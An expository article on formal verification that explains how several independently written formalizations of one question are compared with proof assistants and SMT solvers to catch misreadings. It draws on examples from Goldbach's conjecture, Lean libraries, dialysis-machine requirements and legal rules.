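# Cross-checking several independent formalizations of one question

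## Why a checked proof can answer the wrong question

Cross-checking independent formalizations tests whether a question keeps its meaning when translated into a formal language. Several people, teams or AI models translate the question independently, and someone then tests whether the translations are logically equivalent, or at least agree on concrete cases. The method is most useful when a computer will check the answer, because the computer checks it only against the translation.

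A formal statement is written in a language with an exact grammar, where each symbol has one definition. Readers of an English sentence about "numbers" have to work out whether zero counts. In a formal statement, the definitions determine whether it does, even if the writer never noticed the question.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that it is done by software called a proof assistant. In Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, people or AI systems write statements and proofs, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, holds over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count, so an author who needs the prime numbers can usually use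 Mathlib's definition.

A solver does a narrower job than a proof assistant, with less help. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common kind, the SMT solver, as combining true-or-false search with special procedures for subjects such as arithmetic. Given some formulas, a solver such as Z3 tries to decide, without human guidance, whether they can all be true together. It is guaranteed to reach an answer only in certain logics. A proof assistant can express far more, but a person or an AI system has to find the proof.

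### What the check covers

The kernel checks whether a proposed proof establishes a given statement. It is not given the question the statement was meant to express. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the kernel's acceptance as showing that the proof is valid for that exact statement, under the stated axioms and library, but not that the statement matches the intended theorem.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, has a two-line example. Suppose an author tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

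Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement, so anyone who tries to prove this one should discover the mistake. But if someone who wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true gives this statement to an AI system, the system could return a disproof, and Lean would correctly accept it. The disproof would show only that the equation has solutions that include zero, which the theorem excludes, so it wouldn't answer the person's question.

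An error that makes the formal statement weaker than the intended question is harder to notice than one that makes it stronger. One statement is weaker than another if the other implies it but it does not imply the other. A weaker formal statement may have a correct proof that leaves the intended question unsettled. The proof passes the check, and no absurd counterexample turns up to reveal the error.

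A checked proof can also be for a different theorem from the one a reader has in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees a paper with a checked file could easily assume that it did.

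A reader who knows Lean can check the two-line statement about Fermat by reading it. Other statements are much longer because the library lacks the definitions they need. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom Math had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the essential definitions took about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit none of the list's regular families. The author thought that by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it.

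A proof is some evidence that the definitions are correct, because some errors would make the statement false and therefore unprovable. An error in the definition of one sporadic group, for example, would probably make the classification false. But a proof is no evidence against errors that make the statement easier to prove.

In the most prominent recent case, the checking was uneven. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about the distribution of the primes, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies the statement and the proof separately. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, and several checkers, some written by outside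 contributors in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. As Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026), people use several checkers in the hope that a bug in one will not also be in another.

So people and machines had repeated every step on the proof side. For the statement, the communities relied on Mathlib's single definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had read carefully. For a famous conjecture with a short statement in a well-used library, such reading is good evidence that the formal statement is right. A question formalized last week has no such history. If several authors write its statement separately, that statement has the kind of redundancy that proofs already get.

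### One question in five versions

A small example will serve throughout: is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes? The mathematician Christian Goldbach raised the matter in a letter of 1742, and the claim that the answer is yes bears the name Goldbach's conjecture. Call what the questioner wants to know, before anyone has put it in a formal language, the intended question. A version is one formal statement of it, by one person, team or model. Suppose that five authors produce these:

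- **A:** every even n above 2 is a sum of two primes.
- **B:** for every whole number k of at least 2, the number 2k is a sum of two primes.
- **C:** every even n of at least 2 is a sum of two primes.
- **D:** every even n above 2 is a sum of two odd primes.
- **E:** every even n above 4 is a sum of two odd primes.

A, B and E have the same meaning as the intended question. C and D each contain a misreading, which is a difference in meaning between a version and the intended question. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a version is correct. C is wrong even though it differs from A only in having "of at least" where A has "above". E is correct but changes both the starting point and the kind of prime, so a reviewer who looked for the version furthest from the original wording would probably pick it as the misreading.

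These five are useful because they are short enough to discuss at a blackboard. In practice, the same differences would be inside long definitions.

Headlines can also confuse the conjecture with similar statements. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, announced a "major breakthrough" on Goldbach's conjecture by an OpenAI model. The model had proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two positive whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Lean had checked the proof. Every prime qualifies because it has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture implies this result. But 8 and 12 also qualify, with three prime factors each, so this weaker theorem does not prove the conjecture. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), a preprint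 of December 4, still treats the conjecture as unproved and demonstrates that a misstated form of it can pass every proof check.

### The procedure

Each author first gets the question in ordinary words and formalizes it without seeing anyone else's version. An author who sees another version before finishing may simply repeat it, and a later comparison of the two will find no differences.

The next step is to compare the versions, either by proof or by example. Two versions are equivalent when, under stated background assumptions, each follows from the other, and a solver or a proof assistant can check both directions. Comparing by example means trying the versions on particular cases and looking for a separating example, a case that one version accepts and another rejects. A proof of equivalence covers all cases but may be hard to find. Examples are easy to try, and one separating example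 is enough to show that two versions differ, but versions that agree on many examples may still differ on untested cases.

The authors or the questioner must settle any disagreement between versions. If two versions are not equivalent, at most one can match the intended question, but the disagreement does not show which, if either, is right. A vote among the authors would not settle it, because the majority may have made the same mistake. Someone has to go back to the questioner, who may discover that the original wording was ambiguous and that both authors had read it reasonably.

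The last step is to estimate what errors agreement leaves undetected. Equivalent versions may all match the intended question, or they may contain a shared error, which is the same misreading in two or more versions. Comparing the versions cannot distinguish these cases. How far to trust agreement therefore depends on how often authors make the same mistake, which must be estimated from evidence about authors.

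### Where the idea came from

Checking a result by having it worked out twice is much older than formal languages. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to Dionysius Lardner, who in 1834 recommended giving the same computation to "separate and independent computers", meaning people. Lardner thought the check was even more decisive if they used different methods.

Software engineers took up the idea in the 1970s under the name N-version programming: several teams write the same program, all the programs run on the same input, and the majority output is used. The teams usually started from one specification, the description of what the program must do, so an error in it would reach every program. Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues (1981), in *Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process Control Software*, applied the duplication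 a step earlier, to the specification. They used two sets of specifications, developed independently in a formal language, for a pilot program modeled on the safety software of nuclear power plants. They checked the specifications against the plant's functional requirements and for internal consistency, then compared the two sets by symbolic execution, which runs a description on symbols instead of particular numbers so that one run covers many inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, credit this approach with finding and repairing faults in the specifications before the separate programs existed.

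John Kelly and Avizienis also used more than one specification, but one person wrote all three, each in a different language: the formal language OBJ, a semi-formal design language called PDL, and English. Knight and Leveson fairly criticize the independence of these specifications as "syntactic only". Writing a requirement in three languages may expose a gap that is hard to see in one, but if the writer has misunderstood the requirement, all three versions will very likely contain the same mistake.

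By 1990 Avizienis could list only two practical trials of multiple specifications. One used three specifications that were "derived together", and the other used two from independent efforts. He still expected specifications to become more dependable if two were written independently, in two formal languages, and tested against each other. The extra work held back all such schemes, since N versions take about N times the work of one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

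### Two meanings of "independent"

In this literature, "independent" has two meanings. The first is procedural and means that the authors worked without contact. As Avizienis recounts it, the original definition of N-version programming used "independent generation" to mean that the people or groups did not interact over the programming. Versions produced this way are *separately written*. An organizer can arrange this and later check the messages to see whether anyone broke the rules.

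The second is a fact about outcomes. Errors are *statistically independent* when one author's error makes another's no more likely. If two authors each misread a question one time in ten, and their errors are statistically independent, both will misread it one time in a hundred. Now suppose the organizer's rules are the same, but every error comes from the same misleading wording, which misleads either both authors or neither. Each author still goes wrong one time in ten, but always together with the other, so comparing their versions reveals no errors.

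The misstated Fermat theorem shows how this could happen. Two authors working independently may both have learned from books in which the natural numbers start at 1. If they forget that Lean's start at 0, they will write the same false statement, and a proof assistant will confirm that their versions are equivalent. Ambiguous source text can also lead to shared errors. Avizienis warns that defects in a specification are likely to cause related faults in otherwise independent efforts.

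The founders of N-version programming distinguished the two meanings, calling it a "fundamental conjecture" that separate work would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults. Later users often assumed the conjecture was true. Knight and Leveson point out that the project with two nuclear specifications assumed its two programs were independent and never tested this, because the researchers counted outputs as correct wherever they agreed. Knight and Leveson suspected that people solving a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work alone, for example in handling boundary conditions, which is where C differs from A. They tested the independence assumption with twenty-seven separately written programs, which failed together substantially more often than statistical independence would predict.

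## Writing the versions separately

Authors who never speak to each other can still pick up the same misreading from what they read, the people they ask or the notation they use. An organizer therefore has to consider these as well as keep the authors apart.

### The brief

The simplest brief is the questioner's text, sent to everyone word for word. If the versions then differ, their authors must have read the same words differently. The drawback is that every author also receives any flaw in the text, which can be a very plain one. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment at UCLA in which six teams wrote the same flight-control program. Only two of the 93 faults were shared faults that came from the specification, and they were caused by illegible text and a failure to act on a change in the specification.

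When nobody has formalized a question yet, only the questioner, not the organizer, should remove ambiguities from its text. Whoever removes an ambiguity chooses a reading, and every author inherits it. Knight and Leveson did rewrite their specification before giving it to their students, because an earlier experiment had run into ambiguities in the same problem. That made sense for a study of programming mistakes.

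Avizienis's rule is that a specification should state what the program must do and leave out hints about how, and it carries over well here. In a brief on Goldbach's conjecture, a harmless-looking note that even numbers have the form 2k would push every author toward version B, where k should start at 2 but is easy to start at 1 by mistake.

Sending each author a different paraphrase would keep one misleading phrase from reaching them all, but each paraphrase already reflects someone's interpretation of the question. Suppose one author receives "Pick an even number above 2. Are there always two primes that add up to it?" This sounds a little more as if the primes must be different. An author who takes it that way will treat 4 and 6 as counterexamples, because they can only be written as 2 + 2 and 3 + 3. Comparing the versions will reveal the difference, but the organizer then has to find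 out whether the author or the paraphrase caused it. Sending everyone the same paraphrase is worse than sending different paraphrases or the original, because it adds the paraphraser's mistakes and hides the original wording.

Authors could also interview the questioner. This gets closest to the intended question, since an author can ask about things the text leaves out. But interviews take a lot of effort, and they aren't fully separate, because a questioner who had to think about whether 2 counts in the first interview will probably explain it differently in the second.

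There is little evidence on how these briefs compare. In seven of the nine experiments that Bishop tabulates, all the teams worked from a single specification. A reasonable default is to give everyone the original text, and to add one author who works from an interview if the answer matters enough to justify the extra work.

### Answering the authors' queries

People writing separate versions will have questions, and a careless answer can influence how they interpret the text. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants turned parts of Australia's Copyright Act into computer code. They could not talk to each other, but they could question one contact person at any time. In an arrangement like this, a contact person who chats about the law may unintentionally give all the coders the same interpretation.

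To prevent this, Knight and Leveson took and answered questions by e-mail. They sent an answer to all the programmers only when the question revealed a general flaw in the specification. Avizienis describes a stricter system. A coordinating team receives every query in writing, consults experts if necessary, and replies either to one team or to all of them. It also files the correspondence, so that if two programs are later found to have related faults, someone can search the file for a "fault leak", Avizienis's term for any channel that could have carried a mistake from one team to another.

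If the organizer replies only to the author who asked, the others have to guess. Some will guess wrong, and the comparison will then show a difference that the questioner has already settled, which wastes some time. Sending everyone a wrong answer does more damage, because all the versions will contain the same error and the comparison will show no difference. So the organizer should send every author only what the questioner has confirmed, preferably in the questioner's own words, and then check that each author has acted on it.

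Queries about particular cases are safer than queries about meaning. "Do you mean odd primes?" suggests a reading, whereas "Does 2 + 2 count as a way of writing 4?" does not, and a questioner who knows no formal language can answer it. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that translates English claims about Java code into formal ones. When two plausible translations remain, Monty presents the user with a concrete case on which they differ. For one claim about inserting an element into a list, the case is inserting "null", Java's marker for the absence of an object. The experiments used a program that knew the right answer in place of a user, so they do not show how well people answer such queries.

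The number of queries is informative too. Bishop reports an average of 150 per team in one NASA experiment and 11 in a later one on flight control. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, report that during Boeing's work on the 7J7 airliner, the separate programming teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they irreparably lost their independence. If a text draws this many queries, the organizer should return it to the questioner and start again with new authors.

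In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had a language model formalize safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Each request ran with no memory of earlier ones, which isolated the versions better than any rule can when people write them. But the model could not get clarification, and a model in that position may resolve an ambiguity without mentioning it.

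### What strangers still share

Authors who have never met, or models in separate sessions, still have a good deal in common:

- The wording of the question, including whatever it leaves out.
- Textbooks and teaching. Every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both of the universities where they recruited. They blamed typical gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and thought the specification was not at fault.
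- Tools and manuals. Avizienis gives the example of two teams using the same faulty compiler.
- Formal libraries and their conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Two authors who forget this will go wrong in the same cases.
- Training data, if the authors are AI models. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same public text and Lean code.

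The choice of authors determines which of these influences vary. Repeated samples from one model are the cheapest option and vary the least. They can still differ in slips and in how they resolve ambiguities that the model has no firm habit of reading one way. Hall and Eiers took five samples for each of 64 requirements, with the model's randomness set high, and for 12 of the requirements the samples were not all equivalent. Two of the requirements set limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL/min, and the samples disagreed at exactly 200. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' list example, one candidate has a stray parenthesis and another wrongly excludes insertion at the end of the list. But a model that habitually takes "number" to include zero will probably do so in all five samples, and their agreement is then very weak evidence that this reading is correct.

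Models from other vendors should differ in some of these habits, but how many has to be measured. Later sections report what researchers have found about models that get the same questions wrong.

People differ in what they have read and in their weaknesses. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. The faults found by testing the programs against each other all came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five were in only one program, and two were each in two programs. So people often, but not always, interpret an incomplete or ambiguous requirement differently. Experience does not guarantee that a programmer's faults will differ from other people's. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

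Versions written by people from different professions might differ the most, because the writers bring different background assumptions. A programmer may treat "within 30 days" as 720 hours, while a lawyer will ask whether the first day counts. Witt and colleagues recommend that teams encoding legislation include experts in the area of law, in statutory interpretation and in programming, but they want these experts to work together. All three coders in their experiment had legal training, so it can't show whether people from different professions make different mistakes.

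There is direct evidence that repeated samples expose some ambiguities, and a little that people fill gaps differently. The rest of the ranking, which puts other vendors' models above repeated samples and people from other professions above both, is conjecture. Safety engineers have little more evidence to go on. Ashmore and colleagues quote a joint position in which international nuclear regulators concede that the choice of methods for making programs fail differently rests on engineering judgment, with limited support from research. On a small budget, a few samples from each of two or three vendors' models plus one person who knows the subject seems a sensible mix, and would add more than ten further samples from the same model.

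### Choosing the formal language

Versions written in the same language are easy to compare, but a second language can expose errors that come from the conventions of the first. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If the Lean authors forget this, their versions will disagree with one that uses integers in another language, where 3 − 5 is −2. However, someone must translate one version before comparing the two, and the translator can add a mistake or accidentally repair one.

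Bishop is more doubtful than Avizienis about the value of a second language. In the experiments he reviews, the choice of programming language had little to do with the number of common faults. He also calls the benefit of using several specifications uncertain and warns that they may not be equivalent. That is a good reason not to build one system from two specifications, but it is no objection to cross-checking, which is meant to find out whether the versions are equivalent.

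What a language can express matters more than its notation. Hall and Eiers used a logic that describes the dialysis machine at a single moment, with true-or-false conditions and simple arithmetic. This logic suits an automatic solver, but it can only approximate "remain" in the requirement that the blood pump stop and remain stopped. Every author who uses this logic will lose the same part of the meaning.

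### The shared vocabulary

The organizer must also decide whether to give authors a shared vocabulary, which is a list of symbols and definitions that they all must use and that states what type of thing each symbol applies to. This is the hardest choice in the procedure, because the versions may be impossible to compare without a shared vocabulary, but providing one settles part of how the question is interpreted before anyone starts writing.

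*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) points out that a formula has no meaning in ordinary language until someone states what its symbols stand for. Nothing in the formula Cube(A) determines that "Cube" means a cube rather than, say, a room. If two authors choose different symbols, someone has to work out how the symbols correspond before a solver can compare the versions.

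In the first week of a study by Witt and colleagues, three coders invented their own terms, and on average a pair of coders shared only 4.27% of them. Before the second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on key terms, and the overlap rose to 57.64%. The comparison is rough because there were only three coders and they worked on different sections of the Act each week, but the increase is large enough to suggest that agreed terms help.

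The overlap in complete rules rose only from 0% to 1.01%. The program that counted the matches compared the rules' text rather than their meaning, so this figure may overstate how much the coders disagreed about the law. If one coder writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another writes it as two, the program counts them as different even though they are equivalent.

Some differences were harder to dismiss. For the exception that allows copying for research or study, one coder used a single term where another used eight to cover cases such as work produced by a person lecturing in a course of study. In their preliminary report on the experiment, *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021) attributed the remaining differences to the difficulty of interpreting statutes, this uneven level of detail, and the coding language.

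#### When a distinction is missing

An example adapted from Brunello and colleagues shows the danger of a shared vocabulary. A teacher asks: is there one exam that every student passed? The organizer gives all authors two symbols:

- Student(x): x is a student.
- PassedSomeExam(x): x passed some exam.

The closest formula the list allows is "for every x, if Student(x), then PassedSomeExam(x)". Suppose there are two students, Ana, who passed only algebra, and Ben, who passed only logic. The formula is true, but the answer to the teacher's question is no. Every author who sticks to the list will make this mistake, and a solver will confirm that their versions are equivalent.

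The problem disappears if the organizer replaces the second symbol with Exam(y), for "y is an exam", and Passed(x, y), for "x passed y". Authors can now write either of two statements:

- There is a y such that Exam(y) and, for every x, if Student(x), then Passed(x, y).
- For every x, if Student(x), then there is a y such that Exam(y) and Passed(x, y).

The first is what the teacher asked. A careless author may still write the second, but it will differ from a correct version, as the example of Ana and Ben shows.

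Hall and Eiers included a list of 85 variables in every prompt. To test their method, they altered each of the 64 requirements by hand to introduce a fault. The solver could distinguish 63 of the altered requirements from the originals, but not the remaining one, because the 85 variables could not express the difference.

#### When a definition is wrong

A faulty definition can do even more harm than a missing one. Suppose the shared vocabulary for Goldbach's conjecture counts 1 as a prime, as Goldbach himself did. Version C was wrong because it included 2, which is not a sum of two primes, and version D was wrong because 4 is not a sum of two odd primes. With 1 as a prime, 2 = 1 + 1 and 4 = 1 + 3, so both cases hold. The five versions already agreed above 4, since an even number that large can be a sum of two primes only if both are odd. All five are now equivalent, so every author has the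 same misreading, and comparing the versions no longer reveals the original mistakes in C and D.

Even a tool that the organizer supplies to make results comparable can contribute to a shared error. Knight and Leveson gave every programmer a function for comparing numbers to a limited precision, so that rounding differences would not look like failures. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of angles, although the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. This would have been correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding, combined with the supplied function's limited precision, sometimes made the result wrong in borderline cases.

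#### Reducing the risk

A detailed vocabulary is safer than a coarse one, because authors can define PassedSomeExam from Exam and Passed but cannot recover Passed from PassedSomeExam. Witt and colleagues advise coders to start with fine distinctions and combine them later, although they warn against splitting terms more than the purpose requires. The questioner should read every definition in plain words before the authors receive the list. Authors should be free to report that the list lacks a symbol they need. In the exam example, one such report would have revealed the problem.

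The organizer can sometimes use an existing vocabulary instead of inventing terms. Liu and colleagues let their model refer only to the methods that a Java class provides for inspecting an object, such as one that returns the length of a list. The drawback is that candidates cannot express any property that those methods do not reveal.

The alternative is to let authors choose their own terms and connect them afterwards. Witt and colleagues did this for the research exception, using a rule that treats any of one coder's eight terms as the other coder's single term. The person who writes such a rule has seen both versions and wants them to fit together, so the rule may hide a real difference. A compromise is to give most authors the shared vocabulary and have at least one work without it. Connecting that version to the others takes extra work, but its author may notice what the shared vocabulary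 leaves out.

### The authors' record

Each author should keep a short record while writing, and hand it in before seeing another version. It should state what the author assumed where the text was silent, which alternatives the author rejected and why, and what remains in doubt. For version E of Goldbach's conjecture it might read:

> I assumed the same prime may appear twice. I considered allowing 2 as one of the primes, but it makes no difference above 4. I left out 4 because it is obviously 2 + 2, but I'm not sure whether the questioner wants it included.

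Anyone who later has to explain why E starts at 6 and A at 4 can quickly find the answer in these records. The records are also useful when the versions agree. If three authors each note that they assumed zero was excluded, the questioner can check that assumption, which comparing the versions would not have revealed.

Doubts are worth recording too. Knight and Leveson's work logs recorded only hours, but the researchers also used a questionnaire to ask the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest. The answers were "surprisingly similar". When several authors report trouble with the same phrase, their agreement about it deserves less trust. Witt and colleagues' coders put an asterisk in the description of any term that needed human interpretation, which takes almost no effort.

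Authors cannot record an assumption they never noticed making. Whoever wrote version D may have forgotten that 2 is prime, and would then have nothing to write down. If an AI model explains a formula after writing it, the explanation may not be the reason it chose that formula. It is better to ask the model to list the possible readings first and then formalize one of them.

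## Comparing versions with an automatic solver

If two versions use the same symbols, a solver can often compare them in under a second by searching for a case where they disagree.

### The two queries

Call the versions P and Q. Let C stand for the background constraints, which are facts that hold whichever version is right, for example that a flow of liquid cannot be less than zero. The solver receives two queries:

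1. Can C, P and "not Q" be true together?
2. Can C, Q and "not P" be true together?

A set of formulas is *satisfiable* if all of them can be true together, and *unsatisfiable* otherwise. If both queries are unsatisfiable, no case that obeys C separates P from Q, so the versions are equivalent under C. If either query is satisfiable, the solver returns variable values that make it true, and those values are a separating example.

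Hall and Eiers illustrate the check with one of their requirements for a dialysis machine. The temperature of the dialysate, the fluid that carries waste away from the blood, must be "within 33 to 40°C". The text leaves open whether 33 and 40 themselves are acceptable, and three formalizations treat them differently (T is the temperature):

- **P:** 33 < T < 40
- **Q:** 33 ≤ T ≤ 40
- **R:** 33 < T ≤ 40

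In the query "Q and not P", Q is true when T is from 33 to 40, and P is false when T is 33 or less, or 40 or more. Only 33 and 40 meet both conditions, and the solver finds one of them by working with the inequalities. Someone who instead tried a few temperatures at random, say 31.5, 36.7 and 42, would see all three versions agree.

| Pair | First true, second false | Second true, first false |
|---|---|---|
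| P and Q | no case | 33 or 40 |
| P and R | no case | 40 |
| R and Q | no case | 33 |

The two answers also show which version is stronger. Here P implies R and R implies Q, but neither implication holds in reverse. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) uses a solver to order pools of candidate formulas by strength. Neither this order nor a formula's frequency in the pool shows which formula the questioner meant. Picking the most common formula was unsafe in five of 20 cases about cloud security.

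### When the solver cannot decide

The solver sometimes returns "unknown" or runs out of time. Whether this can happen depends on the logic. Hall and Eiers use linear arithmetic, which adds variables together and multiplies them only by fixed numbers. For such formulas, a solver with enough time and memory always reaches an answer.

No program can decide whether two statements are equivalent for every pair of statements about whole numbers that combine multiplication with phrases such as "for every n". For example, version D of Goldbach's conjecture, which asks for two odd primes, is false because 4 is not the sum of two odd primes. D is therefore equivalent to the correct version, A, only if A is also false, so deciding whether they are equivalent would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

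An "unknown" result is not evidence that the versions agree or that they differ. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) presents a tool that checks translations of English sentences into logic. The tool gives the solver Z3 three seconds per comparison and returns no verdict if Z3 fails. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) drops such cases from its evaluation, so its results cover only formulas that the solver can handle. In a cross-check, it is best to record "unknown" as a separate result, then allow more time or move the comparison to a proof assistant.

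### Background constraints that hide a difference

A fact missing from C can cause false alarms. One dialysis requirement sets a limit on air bubbles for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min". If one author writes "at most 200" and another writes "from 0 to 200", their versions differ for a flow of −5, which cannot occur. Adding to C that flows are never negative removes the false alarm.

A false or overly strong fact in C does more harm, because it removes real differences. Another requirement is that the machine must go into bypass mode, which keeps the dialysate away from the filter, when the dialysate's conductivity (a measure of its salt content) leaves the permitted range. A separate requirement is that the conductivity must stay between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm.

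If the organizer puts this second requirement into C, the conductivity can never leave the range. A version that demands bypass mode when the conductivity leaves the range then counts as equivalent to one that demands only an alarm, because C excludes the malfunctions that both rules are meant to handle. Hall and Eiers avoided this mistake by keeping the other requirements out of C when they compared samples.

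In the extreme case, C contradicts itself. Nothing can satisfy it, so both queries are unsatisfiable whatever P and Q are, and every pair of versions counts as equivalent. Singh and colleagues point out that two self-contradictory formulas also count as equivalent, however different they look.

The organizer can guard against this by first using the solver to check whether C can be true, alone and then with each version. Repeating the comparison without C also helps. If a difference appears only in the second run, the questioner can judge whether the separating example really is impossible.

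### Repeated samples of the dialysis requirements

Hall and Eiers's five samples disagreed on 12 of the 64 requirements, including the temperature requirement. The samples for that requirement fell into two groups, however, rather than the three in the illustration.

Five samples can give at most five different versions of a requirement, but the published counts include 14 distinct formulas for a requirement about anticoagulant and six for each of two others. Perhaps a sample that split a requirement into several formulas was counted several times. If so, some of the 12 disagreements may come from how the samples divided up the text rather than from different readings of it.

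The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rewrote each of the 12 requirements. It was given the solver's evidence of how the samples differed and told to change as little as possible. Five new samples were generated from each rewritten requirement, and the process was repeated if they still disagreed. Within five rounds, all the samples for each of the 12 requirements were equivalent.

This does not show that the rewrites kept the intended meaning, and some probably did not. The original anticoagulant requirement has the pump deliver the drug "at the set rate or set volume during treatment". The rewrite changes this to "at exactly the set rate", which removes the option of a set volume. Under another requirement, the blood pump "cannot be started anymore" once staff have confirmed an empty dialyzer. In the rewrite it cannot be "started or kept running", which adds a duty to stop a pump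 that is already on. Even the temperature requirement changed. The rewrite added "inclusive", which settles the endpoints, but it also replaced "parameter" with "setting", and a machine set to 39 degrees may deliver fluid at 41.

The process stops as soon as the samples agree, and they can agree even when the rewrite clearly states the wrong rule, because the new samples formalize the rewrite and so repeat its mistakes. Hall and Eiers have a user review the final text, but a user who sees only a clear, plausible sentence could easily miss that "or set volume" has disappeared. It would be safer to show the original next to the rewrite and ask whether 33 degrees, the separating example, is acceptable.

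Hall and Eiers also tested whether the solver could detect deliberate changes. They made 256 altered requirements, modeled on faults in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about dialysis machines, and compared each with the original formula. The solver distinguished 249 (97.3%) from the original. The detection rate was highest for changes that suppressed an alarm (64 of 64) and lowest for changed limits (60 of 64).

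This tests the comparison when one version is a trusted original. It doesn't measure how often a second author would avoid the first author's mistake, which would require planting errors in a different way. It does show why comparing versions is useful. In the smaller test, 64 requirements were altered by hand, and every altered set was still free of contradictions, including one where the change reversed what the machine must do when the dialysate is too cold. Checking a single version for contradictions would therefore have caught none of the 64 changes.

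### Translating back and formalizing again

A cheaper-looking alternative starts from only one formalization of the original text. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, proceed as follows:

1. A language model formalizes the original text.
2. In a fresh request, the model translates the formula back into English.
3. In another fresh request, it formalizes that English.
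4. Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

They tried this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 227 rules of Texas law, 150 about traffic and 77 about hunting and fishing. When the formulas differed, the model judged which step had first lost meaning, then redid that step and all later steps, up to three times.

| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
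|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 diagnosed the first step as the source of the problem most of the time. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the final rates rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife. Seven of the results that Amrollahi and colleagues count as failures were "unknown" or errors.

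To test whether rules that passed the check were more likely to have kept their meaning, they used a smaller language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It compared each original rule with the English from step 2. They counted a rule as having "drifted" if the model classed the two as contradictory or unrelated. After repair, drift was about 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed the solver's check as among rules that passed. For GPT-5.2 on traffic law, for example, 34.6% of the rules that failed had drifted, compared with 13.7% of those that passed.

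A failed check is a useful warning, but often a false one. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing the solver's results and judged as faithful 13 of the 14 that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed. In those eight cases, the meaning was presumably lost when the formalization was translated back. The sample is tiny, and the drift measure is noisy because the smaller model is not a legal specialist. By that measure, about 15% of the passing rules had drifted, both before and after repair.

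A pass is weaker evidence, because the second formula is derived from the first rather than written separately. Suppose a model formalizes Goldbach's conjecture as version D, which translates back to "every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd primes". A competent model will turn that sentence into D again, and the solver will confirm that the two formulas are equivalent. Step 3 cannot catch the added "odd" because it does not use the original question. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check passes if the first step drops a condition and the third reproduces the omission.

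Better translators therefore make the check less sensitive to mistakes in step 1, because they translate a wrong formula into English and back more reliably. The results of Clark and Katz fit this. They put a single error into each of a set of correct formulas, then used small open models to run the altered formulas through the same kind of round trip. On two sets of short, artificial sentences, the check rejected only 22% and 16% of the wrong formulas. On longer sentences, it rejected almost all of the wrong formulas but also 99% of the correct ones, probably because the models could no longer translate reliably in either direction.

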